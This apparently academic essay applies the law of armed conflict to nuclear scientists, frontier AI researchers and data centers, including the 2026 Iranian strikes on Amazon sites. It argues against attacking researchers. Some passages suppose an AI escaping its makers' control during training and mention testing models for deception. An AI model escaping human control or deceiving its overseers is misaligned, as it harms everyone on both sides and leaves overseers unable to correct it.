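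Schmitt's test, first proposed in 2004, is more careful than Parks's because it depends on what a person does. He asks how critical an act is to "the direct application of violence against the enemy", and he counts someone as taking a direct part if they perform an indispensable function in making that violence possible. For a nuclear scientist, he would consider how advanced the programme is, how much a weapon would change the fighting and whether the state could deliver it. He would also consider what the scientist does, how critical that work is, and whether the scientist belongs to the programme or does general research that is useful to it.

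These are sensible questions, but the test is hard to limit. A power station worker may also be indispensable to the use of force. Schmitt can exclude him by stressing the words "direct application of violence", but a physicist whose weapon does not exist yet is not obviously any closer to that violence. Schmitt could answer that a nuclear weapon affects the enemy's operations as soon as a state possesses it, which shortens the causal chain. But years of work may still separate a design from a weapon.

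Writing five days after Israel's first strikes in June 2025, Schmitt said he did not have enough facts to decide whether they were lawful. Based on open sources, he leaned towards thinking the attacks on the scientists were lawful, but he expected lawyers he respected to disagree. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the lawyer D'Alessandra calls for assessing case by case how directly each scientist's work contributed to military action. That method is right, but two lawyers could agree on every fact about a scientist and still disagree about whether designing weapons counts as direct participation.

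### Israel's published defence

Israel's Foreign Ministry argues that scientists at SPND, which belongs to Iran's Ministry of Defence, were taking a direct part in hostilities by developing and assembling nuclear weapons. Its paper, updated in August 2025 and reprinted in the legal magazine JUSTICE (2026), says they all had "exceptional, necessary expertise" and were using it for the specific purpose of deploying nuclear weapons against Israel. The paper concludes that they were working towards "a pivotal effect on the outcome of the armed conflict".

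This wording closely follows the footnote about exceptional experts, and the reference to a specific purpose is meant to establish belligerent nexus. Israel's strongest support on causation is the reference to assembly. One expert at the 2006 meeting accepted that making a weapon could, in some circumstances, be a measure immediately preparatory to a concrete military operation. If SPND's scientists had been assembling a warhead for a strike that Iran had already planned, even the Red Cross's test might have covered them. But the passage does not identify such an operation or describe what each scientist was doing.

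The paper also relies on the disputed claim, which appears in JUSTICE's opening summary, that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict for years. If they had not, the scientists whom Israel killed in its first strikes could not have taken part in hostilities, because there were none before those strikes.

Several scholars reject the defence. Dumont and Budelmann conclude that deliberately attacking the scientists was a war crime, and that their deaths could be lawful only as incidental harm from attacks on military objectives. Zwanenburg thinks the attacks seem to have violated the law, though he acknowledges that some states and commentators find the ICRC's test too strict. In his Persian article *Targeted Killing of Nuclear Scientists in Israel's Attack on Iran*, Shahram Zarneshan calls Israel's interpretation expansive and unilateral. He notes that Israeli officials placed the scientists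 at the heart of the hostilities because of their role in a programme that could potentially lead to weapons of mass destruction. But the ICRC's test requires likely harm, not just the capacity to cause it.

### Scientists in the armed forces

Unlike civilians, scientists who belong to the armed forces are lawful targets at any time, whatever their duties. The main exceptions are medical and religious staff and people who have surrendered or can no longer fight. An enemy may therefore attack an army physicist who tests boots, even when he is asleep, but not a sleeping civilian who is the only person who understands a nuclear warhead. This distinction is hard to defend on McMahan's or Fabre's account of liability, but it has advantages as a legal rule because membership is usually easier to establish than responsibility, and a state can decide whom to put in uniform.

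In the brochure edition of the Guidance, the ICRC treats contractors and civilian employees, including those who work for a defence ministry, as civilians unless the state has formally incorporated them into its forces or has in effect given them a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role in the fighting. On the ICRC's view of causation, weapons design is not such a role. Soldiers who leave active duty and return to civilian life become civilians, so a retired officer who teaches physics has the same protection as his colleagues.

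Israel's paper relies on this distinction. According to JUSTICE, Iranian law designates several organisations as armed forces, including the regular army, the Revolutionary Guards and an emergency command called Khatam al-Anbiya. The paper says some of the scientists Israel attacked were military scientists in the regular army and the emergency command. If that is true, Israel did not have to show that those scientists were taking a direct part in hostilities.

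The analyses by Zwanenburg and on Völkerrechtsblog predate the August version of the paper, and they treat the dead scientists as civilians because nothing public indicated otherwise. Dumont and Budelmann accepted that Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel killed in 2020, had worked as a member of the armed forces or something similar. These criticisms therefore apply to the SPND scientists whom Israel says it could attack only because they took a direct part in hostilities, but not to any scientist who was a serving soldier in 2025.

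### How long the loss of protection lasts

Even if designing a weapon were direct participation, the physicist would lose her protection only "for such time as" she took part. The ICRC reads this to mean that civilians lose protection during each hostile act, including the preparations and journeys that form part of it, and regain it afterwards. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". The ICRC defends it by arguing that a civilian who is not participating poses no military threat, and that nobody can reliably predict whether she will participate again.

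An expert at the 2006 meeting applied this to munitions workers. Even if their work counted as direct participation, he said, an enemy could attack them only while they were in the factory, where an attack on the building might kill them anyway. By the same reasoning, nobody may attack the physicist at home, and Israel could not lawfully target civilian scientists at home even if it is right about causation.

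The American manual rejects the "revolving door", by which civilians who repeatedly take part would regain protection between acts, and Schmitt shares its view of duration. In a 2006 case about the targeted killing of Palestinian militants, Israel's High Court similarly held that a civilian who joins a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts does not regain protection during short rests, because the rest is only preparation for the next act. Two of the experts the ICRC consulted also preferred to treat participation as a continuous course of conduct, which might run from storing a bomb's components to detonating it.

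This reasoning is persuasive for a man who plants a bomb every week, because it would be strange if he were safe from attack whenever he went home to fetch another. It is less persuasive for a salaried physicist. The court was describing members of an organisation that carried out attacks, and Zwanenburg points out that the court's president, Aharon Barak, did not discuss civilian scientists. If a night's sleep counted as preparation for the next day's design work, the physicist would be a target at every hour for as long as she kept her job, as a soldier is, but she would not have a soldier's right to fight.

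### When the attacker is unsure

The duty to verify a target includes checking whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC says that if doubt remains, the attacker must presume the person is protected. The attacker does not need as much certainty as a criminal court would. The certainty required depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would do.

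One of the 2006 experts gave the example of a sniper who sees two people digging holes on either side of a road. He may suspect them, but they could be repairing the road or laying an electricity line, so he is not yet allowed to shoot. If they then put explosives in the holes and start wiring them, their purpose becomes much clearer. Research on neutrons or explosives can be similarly ambiguous, and an attacker who has planned a killing for months cannot claim, as the sniper might, that he had too little time to resolve the doubt.

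Schmitt takes nearly the opposite approach and would resolve borderline cases in favour of finding direct participation. Otherwise, he argues, soldiers will lose respect for a law that protects people who endanger them. He also thinks a broad interpretation protects civilians as a whole, because it encourages them to stay away from the fighting. That incentive may work for a villager deciding whether to carry ammunition, but less well for a scientist who faces prison if he leaves his job.

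A lawyer could accept Schmitt's broad interpretation and still insist on good evidence about the individual. For the SPND scientists, that would mean evidence of what each was working on in June 2025. Israel may have secret evidence of this, but the public records of the Amad Plan are too old to overcome the presumption of protection.

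## Whether AI researchers can be treated like weapons scientists

None of the strategists who propose preventive force against AI projects recommends killing the people who work on them. But less than three weeks after Israel's first strikes on Iran in June 2025, the American law scholar Kevin Frazier compared AI experts with the nuclear scientists Israel had killed. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, called both groups "few in number and great in military value". He wanted the American government to protect its experts, perhaps somewhat as it protects witnesses. A government that wanted to attack another country's experts could start from the same comparison:

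1. A state may attack some weapons scientists.
2. Frontier AI threatens harm at least as great as the weapons those scientists build.
3. Frontier AI researchers contribute to that harm as closely as the scientists contribute to theirs.
4. A state may therefore attack some frontier AI researchers.

Many lawyers think civilian weapons scientists remain protected from attack even in wartime. The best moral case for attacking one applies only if the scientist is knowingly helping to build a weapon for an unjust use and no milder measure would work. These conditions still apply when the danger is great. A great danger may justify doing more harm to someone who is liable to attack, but it does not determine who is liable.

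### Whether the danger is comparable

AI experts disagree about whether frontier AI will cause a catastrophe at all, whereas nobody who understood the atomic bomb doubted that it would kill many people if dropped on a city. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most dangerous AI development. It reports that many experts see around a 10% chance of human extinction from future AI. It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, and the rest put the chance lower.

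A 10% chance of extinction would be far worse, in expectation, than a single nuclear explosion. Scher and colleagues are right that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to guard against much smaller risks, which is a good reason to regulate AI. But the 10% figure does little to justify treating a particular researcher as liable to attack, because on McMahan's account people are liable only for threats that are real. A government that believes the figure should also believe there was a 90% chance that the researcher it killed would not have helped cause such a catastrophe.

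A defender of the argument can reply that some of the people in charge knowingly accept the risk. Scher and colleagues quote the head of one leading company as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25%. He could not plead ignorance if it happened. The head of another company has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. That is a weak excuse, since a hired killer could say the same. But if it is true, it is also a good reason not to attack him, because the work would continue without him.

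These statements count much less against employees. An engineer may think her employer's estimate is absurdly high, and plenty of experts would agree with her.

### A general-purpose product

Frazier acknowledges that nuclear scientists typically work for a state and only on weapons, while most AI experts work for private firms that sell to both civilian and military customers. Unlike a warhead, which has one purpose, the same frontier model can write a company's payroll software and summarise intelligence reports, and the people who trained it may not know who uses it for what.

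*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) warns that universities, commercial laboratories and even individual researchers could become valid military targets if armies put their work into weapons. Some of those researchers might not know they had contributed. This is a reasonable prediction of what an enemy might claim, but it applies the test for objects to people. If an army later uses a published algorithm, that does not mean the person who invented it took a direct part in hostilities.

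Open military contracts support the comparison with weapons scientists better than repurposed research does. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) reports that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to about $4.3 billion in 2023. On 31 March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared eighteen American technology companies "legitimate targets", claiming that the companies helped design and track assassinations. The Guards conceded that individual employees might appear to threaten nobody, but considered it unrealistic to leave them out.

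Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral researcher at Newcastle University, tests that claim on the data company Palantir in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026). She accepts that a firm's defence contracts and its chief executive's speeches may connect the firm to one side of a war, but she thinks it would be legally problematic to attribute that connection to every employee, including one who maintains the firm's software for hospitals. Employees may also oppose a contract, and an enemy that relied on the contract alone would treat them as participants too. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recall, for example, that Google's workers pressed the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which developed computer vision for military drones.

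Contracts matter most when they show what a particular person does. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by four lawyers at Mayer Brown, warns that an aggressive adversary might treat people who refine AI models for identifying military targets as direct participants in hostilities. It advises companies to state which military uses they will not support. Such a statement might protect staff from a mistaken attack, though an enemy may not believe it.

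### Harm without a hostile plan

A bomb designer works on a weapon that someone may deliberately use, but many people who fear frontier AI expect the worst harm to come from a system whose makers meant no harm and cannot control it. Such an accident is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's requirement of belligerent nexus, which is that an act must be designed to harm one side in support of the other. An AI that escaped control would support neither side and might kill people on both. A government's legal case against a rival's researchers is therefore weaker the more it fears an accident rather than domination by the rival.

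Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial answer when they write that seeking dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". A government that wants the system in order to subdue its rivals does have a hostile plan, but a researcher may know nothing about it. Research also does not begin an armed conflict. Even Schmitt, who interprets direct participation in hostilities broadly, wrote in 2005 that a participant must know her role is indispensable to "a discrete hostile act or series of related acts". He quotes the passage in his Lieber Institute essay. A researcher training a model for general sale has no such act in mind.

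The moral case does not depend on malice in the same way. McMahan's careful motorist is liable although she meant no harm, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' duty to regulate AI, argues that aims such as medical research could never justify unintentionally causing human extinction. A researcher who knowingly helped to impose a serious risk of extinction would be doing something gravely wrong, whatever she hoped to achieve. But the pedestrian in McMahan's case defends himself when the car is already heading for him, whereas someone attacking AI researchers would have to act while experts still disagreed about whether the threat existed.

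Assessing the third premise also requires comparing causal chains. After a warhead is designed, several people have to act before it explodes, including a leader who orders its use. Similarly, when an army uses a model, somebody has to adapt it, connect it to other systems and act on its output. An accident might require fewer human decisions, since if a model escaped control during training, the engineer who started the run could be the last person whose choice mattered.

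This is the best argument that AI researchers stand closer to the harm than weapons designers do. But it applies only to those who run a sufficiently dangerous system, and it assumes that the system becomes capable enough, acquires harmful aims and defeats every safeguard. An attacker who could show all this about a particular run would have a strong reason to stop the computers, but he would still have to explain why he needed to kill the engineer.

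### Large staffs and automated research

Only a few people may know how a secret warhead fits together, but Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their treaty would restrict. Many work outside their own countries. Their nationality doesn't affect their civilian status, but their location matters because an attack on a researcher in a neutral country would also be a use of force against that country. Keskin Kalyon limits her analysis to employees in states that are already at war.

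A claim of self-defence depends on what the attack would prevent, and killing one AI researcher would usually prevent almost none of the expected harm, because many others could do the same work. Dividing the total expected harm among all researchers would give each a large share, because the total is so large, but it wouldn't change how much killing one of them would prevent. The same division would also assign shares to chip makers, investors and paying customers.

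Frazier replies that a few experts matter far more than the rest. He mentions reports of $100 million signing bonuses and notes that about 200 researchers led the work at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The bonuses show that companies value certain people highly. But a company may pay that much to get three months ahead of a competitor, whereas a government that wants to prevent superintelligence needs to slow the whole field.

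AI systems also do much of the work now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Fortune (2026) reported from it that Anthropic's Claude models now write more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面), gives the same figure and adds that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the tasks.

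Handing research to AI makes most engineers easier to replace, but it could make a few people harder to replace. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was unsure whether present methods could give a model good research taste, meaning judgement about which ideas to pursue. If they cannot, the people who have that judgement may now direct far more work. Anthropic also observed that great conceptual advances come years apart and that most progress between them is incremental. Killing the people with the best ideas might therefore delay the next great advance while leaving the incremental work almost untouched. The case for killing nuclear scientists depends on their knowledge dying with them, but a laboratory that hands its research to AI keeps more of its experts' knowledge in its computers.

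### Six people at work

The third premise treats "AI researchers" as one group, but their jobs differ too much for that. Suppose two states are at war, and a private company in one of them sells a general-purpose model to the public and to the army, which uses a version of it to select targets. The company is also training a successor that some of its staff fear they will not be able to control.

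**An academic theorist** has published a method that the company uses to train its models more cheaply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one such advance, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. On Fabre's account, the size of such a contribution counts against the theorist. But she gave her method to everyone, including the enemy's laboratories. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on the law of cyber operations, says that even posting malware online for anyone to use is not direct participation in hostilities, so publishing a training method can hardly be. Killing her would also be pointless, because the paper would still be available.

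An AI researcher whose work was paid for by an army may still bear some responsibility. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia describe AI researchers as "implicated subjects", who contribute to harm or benefit from it without being its direct agents. They do not mean this as an accusation, and they recommend refusing military money where possible. That seems the right kind of response to such a remote contribution.

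A safety researcher tests the successor model for deception and trains it to accept human control. She knows her work may help the company sell the model sooner. On Frowe's account, it matters that she does not intend to contribute to an unjust threat. McMahan might assign her some responsibility for the threat because she lends her skills to a reckless project, but she is also reducing that threat. A government that feared an accident would be foolish to kill her, since she is one of the few people trying to prevent one.

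**A training engineer** runs the computation that will produce the successor, which makes her the closest to a bomb designer. Under the ICRC's test, her work is indirect participation because it develops a capacity. Schmitt's looser test might cover her if the army had ordered the model for a particular use in the war, but not if she is making a general product. Morally, much depends on facts an attacker would struggle to learn, such as what she believes about the danger, whether she has raised objections and whether a colleague could run the job tomorrow. If the successor really is about to escape control and she knows it, McMahan's and Frowe's accounts could make her liable. But killing her would still be unnecessary, because switching off the machines would be enough.

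**An engineer embedded with a military unit** keeps the targeting system working during the campaign. Keskin Kalyon thinks an engineer who helps operate such a system may be taking a direct part in hostilities, even without knowing which strikes will follow. She compares him to someone who trains fighters for a planned attack but does not know its date. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) asks whether an engineer would remain a target for as long as the army used the AI. On the ICRC's reading he would not, because he regains protection when his own participation ends. Nagel and Walzer would probably regard him as part of the attack while he is on duty, and McMahan would add that he is liable only if his side is fighting unjustly. These judgments do not depend on superintelligence and would be the same if his software were 20 years old.

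**The executive** ordered the project and has said in public that it could end in catastrophe. He probably bears more responsibility than anyone he employs, much as McMahan thought the United Fruit executives bore more than the soldiers in Guatemala. In law, though, approving a commercial product is not a hostile act, and signing a contract with the army does not put him in the chain of command. He would lose his protection from attack if he helped plan particular strikes. Otherwise he remains a civilian whom the enemy may not attack, however responsible he is, because the law of war does not exist to punish the guilty.

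A data center technician replaces failed power supplies and checks the cooling. The *Tallinn Manual* does not count general maintenance of computer equipment as direct participation in hostilities, even if someone later uses the equipment in the fighting. The technician's share of responsibility is tiny on every moral account, but he is the most likely to die because he works in the building an enemy would bomb.

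| Role | Direct participation in hostilities | Moral liability to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Academic theorist | No | Very doubtful, even if her idea mattered greatly |
| Safety researcher | No, unless she works on current military operations | Very doubtful, since she is reducing the danger |
| Training engineer | No on the ICRC's test; arguable on Schmitt's if the model is for a particular military use | Possible if the threat is real and she knows it, but killing her would rarely be necessary |
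| Embedded engineer | Possibly, while he helps to operate the targeting system | Possible; for McMahan, only if his side's war is unjust |
| Executive | No, unless he helps to plan or direct attacks | Highest responsibility of the six, if the threat is real |
| Data center technician | No | None or almost none |

The table assumes a war. In peacetime, nobody is taking part in hostilities, and human rights law protects all six. The argument from analogy is therefore weakest in peacetime, which is the situation most advocates of preventive force have in mind. During a war, it comes closest to working for the embedded engineer, but the ordinary rules already cover him, so the analogy is unnecessary.

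### Recruitment, sanctions, arrest and abduction

Governments may still put other kinds of pressure on a researcher who is immune from attack. A foreign government may offer her a better job, as West Germany did with the rocket engineers in Egypt. She loses nothing by hearing the offer, and her employer has no right to her loyalty that would make recruitment an attack. Recruitment may be the most effective measure against a project that depends on a few experts. Its main drawback for a government that fears AI is that she may continue the same work in her new country.

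Visa bans need only slightly more justification, because states have wide freedom to decide which foreigners to admit. Scher and colleagues list such bans among the ordinary pressures that members of their treaty could use. Frazier describes a harsher measure. About a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers, some 50 people, had spent time at American institutions, and he reasons that the United States might have delayed the company by monitoring them and impeding their return to China. He explicitly does not endorse this. Refusing to let a person leave is much more serious than refusing to let her in, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, subject to limited exceptions. Having studied in America is also no evidence that a researcher is dangerous, or that DeepSeek could not have managed without her.

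Governments can also restrict their own experts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect AI's military value to tempt governments to limit researchers' travel and publications. Frazier, who wants the state to protect experts, admits that an expert's own government may be the greater danger. His example is the Soviet geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, whose government began keeping a record of his activities in 1929 and arrested him in 1940. Frazier also says a protection programme would have to be voluntary, partly because the US Constitution limits government interference with freedom of movement.

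Freezing a researcher's bank account is a penalty, so a government should have evidence about what she has done and let her challenge it. A fair rule would sanction people for continuing prohibited work after a warning, not for having the skills to do it. Arrest also requires jurisdiction. A state can outlaw certain research on its own territory and arrest those who do it, but it cannot send its police into another country to arrest someone for work that is legal there. A state might make such domestic arrests under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would encourage whistleblowers and have inspectors interview researchers.

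If it would be wrong to kill a researcher, it is wrong to threaten her with death unless she resigns. Additional Protocol I also forbids threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A warning before a lawful attack on a building may save lives and can be part of the duty of precaution, but it becomes a threat when the attacker has no lawful target and wants to frighten people out of their jobs. When the Revolutionary Guards published their list, they told employees to evacuate and residents within a kilometre to seek safety. But they had described employees as part of the danger, so their warning is hard to read as only a precaution.

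Abduction leaves the victim alive, so an attacker who can capture someone liable to attack should not kill him. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, recalls an American wartime plan to kidnap or kill a German atomic scientist, and sees such plans as products of desperation. In wartime, a state may intern enemy civilians on its territory if its security makes this absolutely necessary. In peacetime, seizing a researcher abroad violates her liberty and the other state's sovereignty. It may also lead to killing if she or her guards resist. Calling abduction the humane alternative makes sense only if the attacker was otherwise entitled to kill her, which is doubtful or plainly false for five of the six people above.

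### Why private persons may not use violence

All the serious proposals for force against AI projects give the decision to governments. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose relies first on diplomacy and economic sanctions, and only states may go further. Anscombe held that only rulers and those acting under them may choose to kill in a conflict. A private citizen who kills a researcher does not have a soldier's exemption from the law of murder, even if their countries are at war.

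There are good reasons to require public authority for preventive coercion. A government can announce a rule, give people time to comply and stop the coercion when they do. It can inspect a data center before deciding whether it is dangerous, and other governments can hold it to its agreements. A private attacker acts on his own estimate of a risk that experts disagree about. If his fear were enough to authorise an attack, someone who believed that delaying AI would lead to the deaths of millions of patients could claim the same right to attack the people who want to slow it down.

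McMahan and Frowe derive the permissions of war from individual self-defence, so they cannot rule out private violence just because the attacker is not a state. Their other conditions do rule it out. The attacker would have to know that the researcher was responsible for a real and unjust threat, that killing her would avert it, and that nothing milder would work. He could not know on present evidence that she was responsible for such a threat. Killing her would almost certainly not avert it, since the company would replace her and its rivals would carry on. He also has lawful ways to oppose the project. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay from within the AI safety community, adds that violence would make the danger worse. It predicts that the stigma of violence would drive the most cautious researchers out of the field and leave AI development to people more comfortable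 with risk.

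## When a data center is a military objective

Most strategists who would use force against an AI project would target a data center. Civilian engineers can lose their protection from attack only through their own acts, and they regain it when they stop, but a building can become a target because of what someone else does in it, even if its owner objects and its staff don't know about it. Lawyers had few real cases to test this on until March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon data centers.

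### The strikes of 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. In the first days, these attacks damaged three sites run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

These strikes happened on 1 and 2 March, Gulf time, but reports date them anywhere from 1 to 3 March, mostly because of time zones. AWS (2026) recorded in its public outage log that objects struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 p.m. Gulf time on Sunday 1 March. Trouble at a second UAE site and at one in Bahrain began the next morning, when it was still 1 March at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. AWS first blamed drones in the early hours of 3 March, Gulf time, which accounts for the latest date.

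Drones hit both UAE sites directly, and in Bahrain one came down near the data center. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that it is unclear whether the Bahrain drone narrowly missed the data center or had another target.

Amazon said on 23 March that drone activity had again disrupted its services in Bahrain, as Bensinger (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*. In April Amazon lost a second group of buildings, and its whole operation there went offline. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed on 21 July to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no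 independent evidence of the attack.

Iran's explanations have varied. Fars, a news agency close to the Guards, said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The Intercept understood the aim as highlighting that role, so the odd wording may be a translation problem. Hickey and colleagues report that Iran also argued that the American military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The German technology site heise online notes in *Iran* that nobody can verify such statements and that they could be excuses for accidental hits. An accident is unlikely in the UAE, where one company's buildings took two direct hits within a day, but it remains possible in Bahrain.

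American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, describes the bombing as a response to the Gulf strikes. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, cites civil society reports of the bombing and says one of the sites reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards. Those links might make the site easier to justify as a target than Amazon's data centers, but the Guards also run large businesses, so the links do not show what the computers were used for.

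The law requires an attacker to justify attacking each building separately, however far a war spreads. On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of about 30 sites connected with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American companies, and called them "enemy technology infrastructure". It argued that Iran's legitimate targets expand "as the scope of the regional war expands to infrastructure war", but that does not justify attacking any particular site on the list.

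### The two-part test

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object, which nobody may attack. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, states outside the treaty also accept this definition.

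An object can make its contribution in any of four ways:

| Route | What it covers | A data center that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Things that are military in themselves, such as tanks and barracks | One that an army built to run its command network |
| Location | Places whose position matters to the fighting, such as a mountain pass | One that blocks an army's advance, whatever its computers do |
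| Purpose | Intended future use | One that an army has arranged to move into next month |
| Use | Present use | One that is running an army's targeting software |

Moffet and Travers suggest that the location criterion could also cover a data center inside a secure military area. Being on a base is good evidence that an army uses the building, but the use is what matters. A commercial data center does not become a target just because it is across the road from a base.

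Lawyers disagree about how directly an object must contribute to the fighting to be a military objective. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* holds that the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate", while a study group of the International Law Association requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Klonowska and Schmitt think the threshold is fairly low on any view. Storing military intelligence or running military AI would clearly meet it, but storing personnel files for park rangers employed by an army engineering corps would not.

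They put more weight on the second part of the test. A definite advantage is one that the attacker can identify, rather than one that might arise. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also treats this as the central question for data centers, and adds that backup copies elsewhere should not affect the assessment. Klonowska and Schmitt similarly think that destroying one of several copies of an army's data still offers a definite advantage, though a smaller one.

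That seems too generous to attackers. Amazon designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one group of buildings, and according to the AWS log, the service kept working normally after the first UAE strike and began to fail only after the second. If an army had kept its files there, the first strike alone would have gained Iran very little. An attacker who plans to hit both sites can fairly count the advantage of the whole operation. But if the attacker knows that the work will move elsewhere within seconds, it is hard to call the advantage of hitting only one site definite.

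Whether a data center is a military objective also depends on the circumstances at the time. If Iran did fire cruise missiles at Amazon's Bahrain site in July, it attacked a facility that had been out of service since April. Iran described the attack as retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant, but that motive doesn't show that the site was contributing to military action.

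### Armies in the commercial cloud

Armed forces rely heavily on companies like Amazon. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle supply the Pentagon under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. Some of this work runs in data centers that only the Pentagon uses. The Intercept quotes the international lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos as saying that an enemy may target a data center used solely or primarily for military applications. But Google says the Pentagon also uses its ordinary public cloud.

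Other armed forces have similar arrangements. Microsoft and AWS have worked with Britain's defence ministry since 2021 on a network that connects soldiers with commanders, ships and drones, and NATO signed a cloud contract with Google in November 2025. An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft data centers in the Netherlands and used the company's cloud to run an OpenAI model. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025. Relying on foreign data centers can spread a war, since an enemy that wanted to destroy those files would have had to attack the Netherlands, which was not fighting.

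Militaries use the same companies' AI models. According to Kahn, several news organisations reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. OpenAI deleted its general ban on military use in 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025, as Buzatu (2026) recounts in *Bombing Clouds*, an article for the ICT4Peace Foundation.

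Military and civilian customers often share machines. Hickey and colleagues explain that software may separate their data even when it sits on the same equipment. On the dominant legal view, one military customer can then make the whole building a military objective, although the attacker must still take account of civilians. SMEX says data centers should not be lawful targets at all. But it also urges companies and governments to separate military from civilian work so that data centers "do not become lawful targets". SMEX thereby accepts that military use can change their status.

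### What Iran would have to show

A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make Amazon's buildings military objectives. Klonowska and Schmitt stress that the object itself must serve the military, or be certain to do so. Otherwise an enemy could lawfully attack an Amazon book warehouse because Amazon also sells computing time to an air force.

There is no public evidence that any army used the three Gulf sites. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep the Defense Department's data in the United States or on the department's own premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore think a military is more likely to have used the Gulf sites to run AI than to store files, because commanders in a fast-moving operation need answers quickly and distance delays them. That is a plausible reason to suspect military use, but not evidence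 that any particular building was used.

The duty to verify targets requires an attacker to resolve that suspicion before attacking. The prevailing view is that an object, like a person, counts as civilian if doubt remains, and the American manual contains a similar presumption. If Iran really struck the sites to identify their role, it attacked before verifying that they were military objectives.

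As with people, the certainty required varies. Klonowska and Schmitt would consider the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. For a large commercial data center, that potential harm should raise the required certainty.

Military use of a data center is unusually hard to verify. Cloud software moves work between buildings according to demand, and outsiders cannot see what a given site is processing. Even the owner may not know. The Intercept has reported that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how Israel's military was using their cloud. Buzatu rightly warns against both ignoring military use whenever civilians share a building and treating every shared building as military. An army that cannot find out what a data center does has an obvious reason to prefer the second approach, but the presumption of civilian status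 rules it out.

Moffet and Travers call Iran's strikes likely war crimes, but find too little information to decide whether the strikes on Tehran were also war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt decline to give a final verdict on Iran's strikes because Iran may have had unpublished intelligence, and legality depends on what an attacker reasonably believed at the time. On the public evidence, the sites were civilian objects.

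A data center's past work does not make it a military objective. The Intercept asked whether an $11 billion Amazon data center in the United States, whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude, is now like a bomb factory. Kalpouzos answered that it depends on what is happening there at the time of the attack. The site could be a target if engineers are adjusting the model for military operations, for instance by improving how it classifies objects. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that having trained a model before an army began to use it is not enough to make a data center a target. A finished model is a file, and by the time an army is using it there are copies elsewhere, so destroying the computers that trained the model would not stop the army from using it.

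### Two training runs

The Gulf sites were running services for customers, whereas advocates of preventive force mostly worry about training runs for models that do not exist yet.

Suppose two states are at war. In one of them, a private company is training a general-purpose model that it will sell to anyone, including schools and banks. A second company is using another data center to train a model that the defence ministry ordered for planning air operations. Neither model is finished, and no soldier has used either data center.

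The site working for the ministry resembles an arms factory, which an enemy may bomb before anyone fires the shells it makes. Producing something for the army is a present military use of the building, so it satisfies the first part of the test. Klonowska and Schmitt include training military AI among the uses that can make a data center a military objective.

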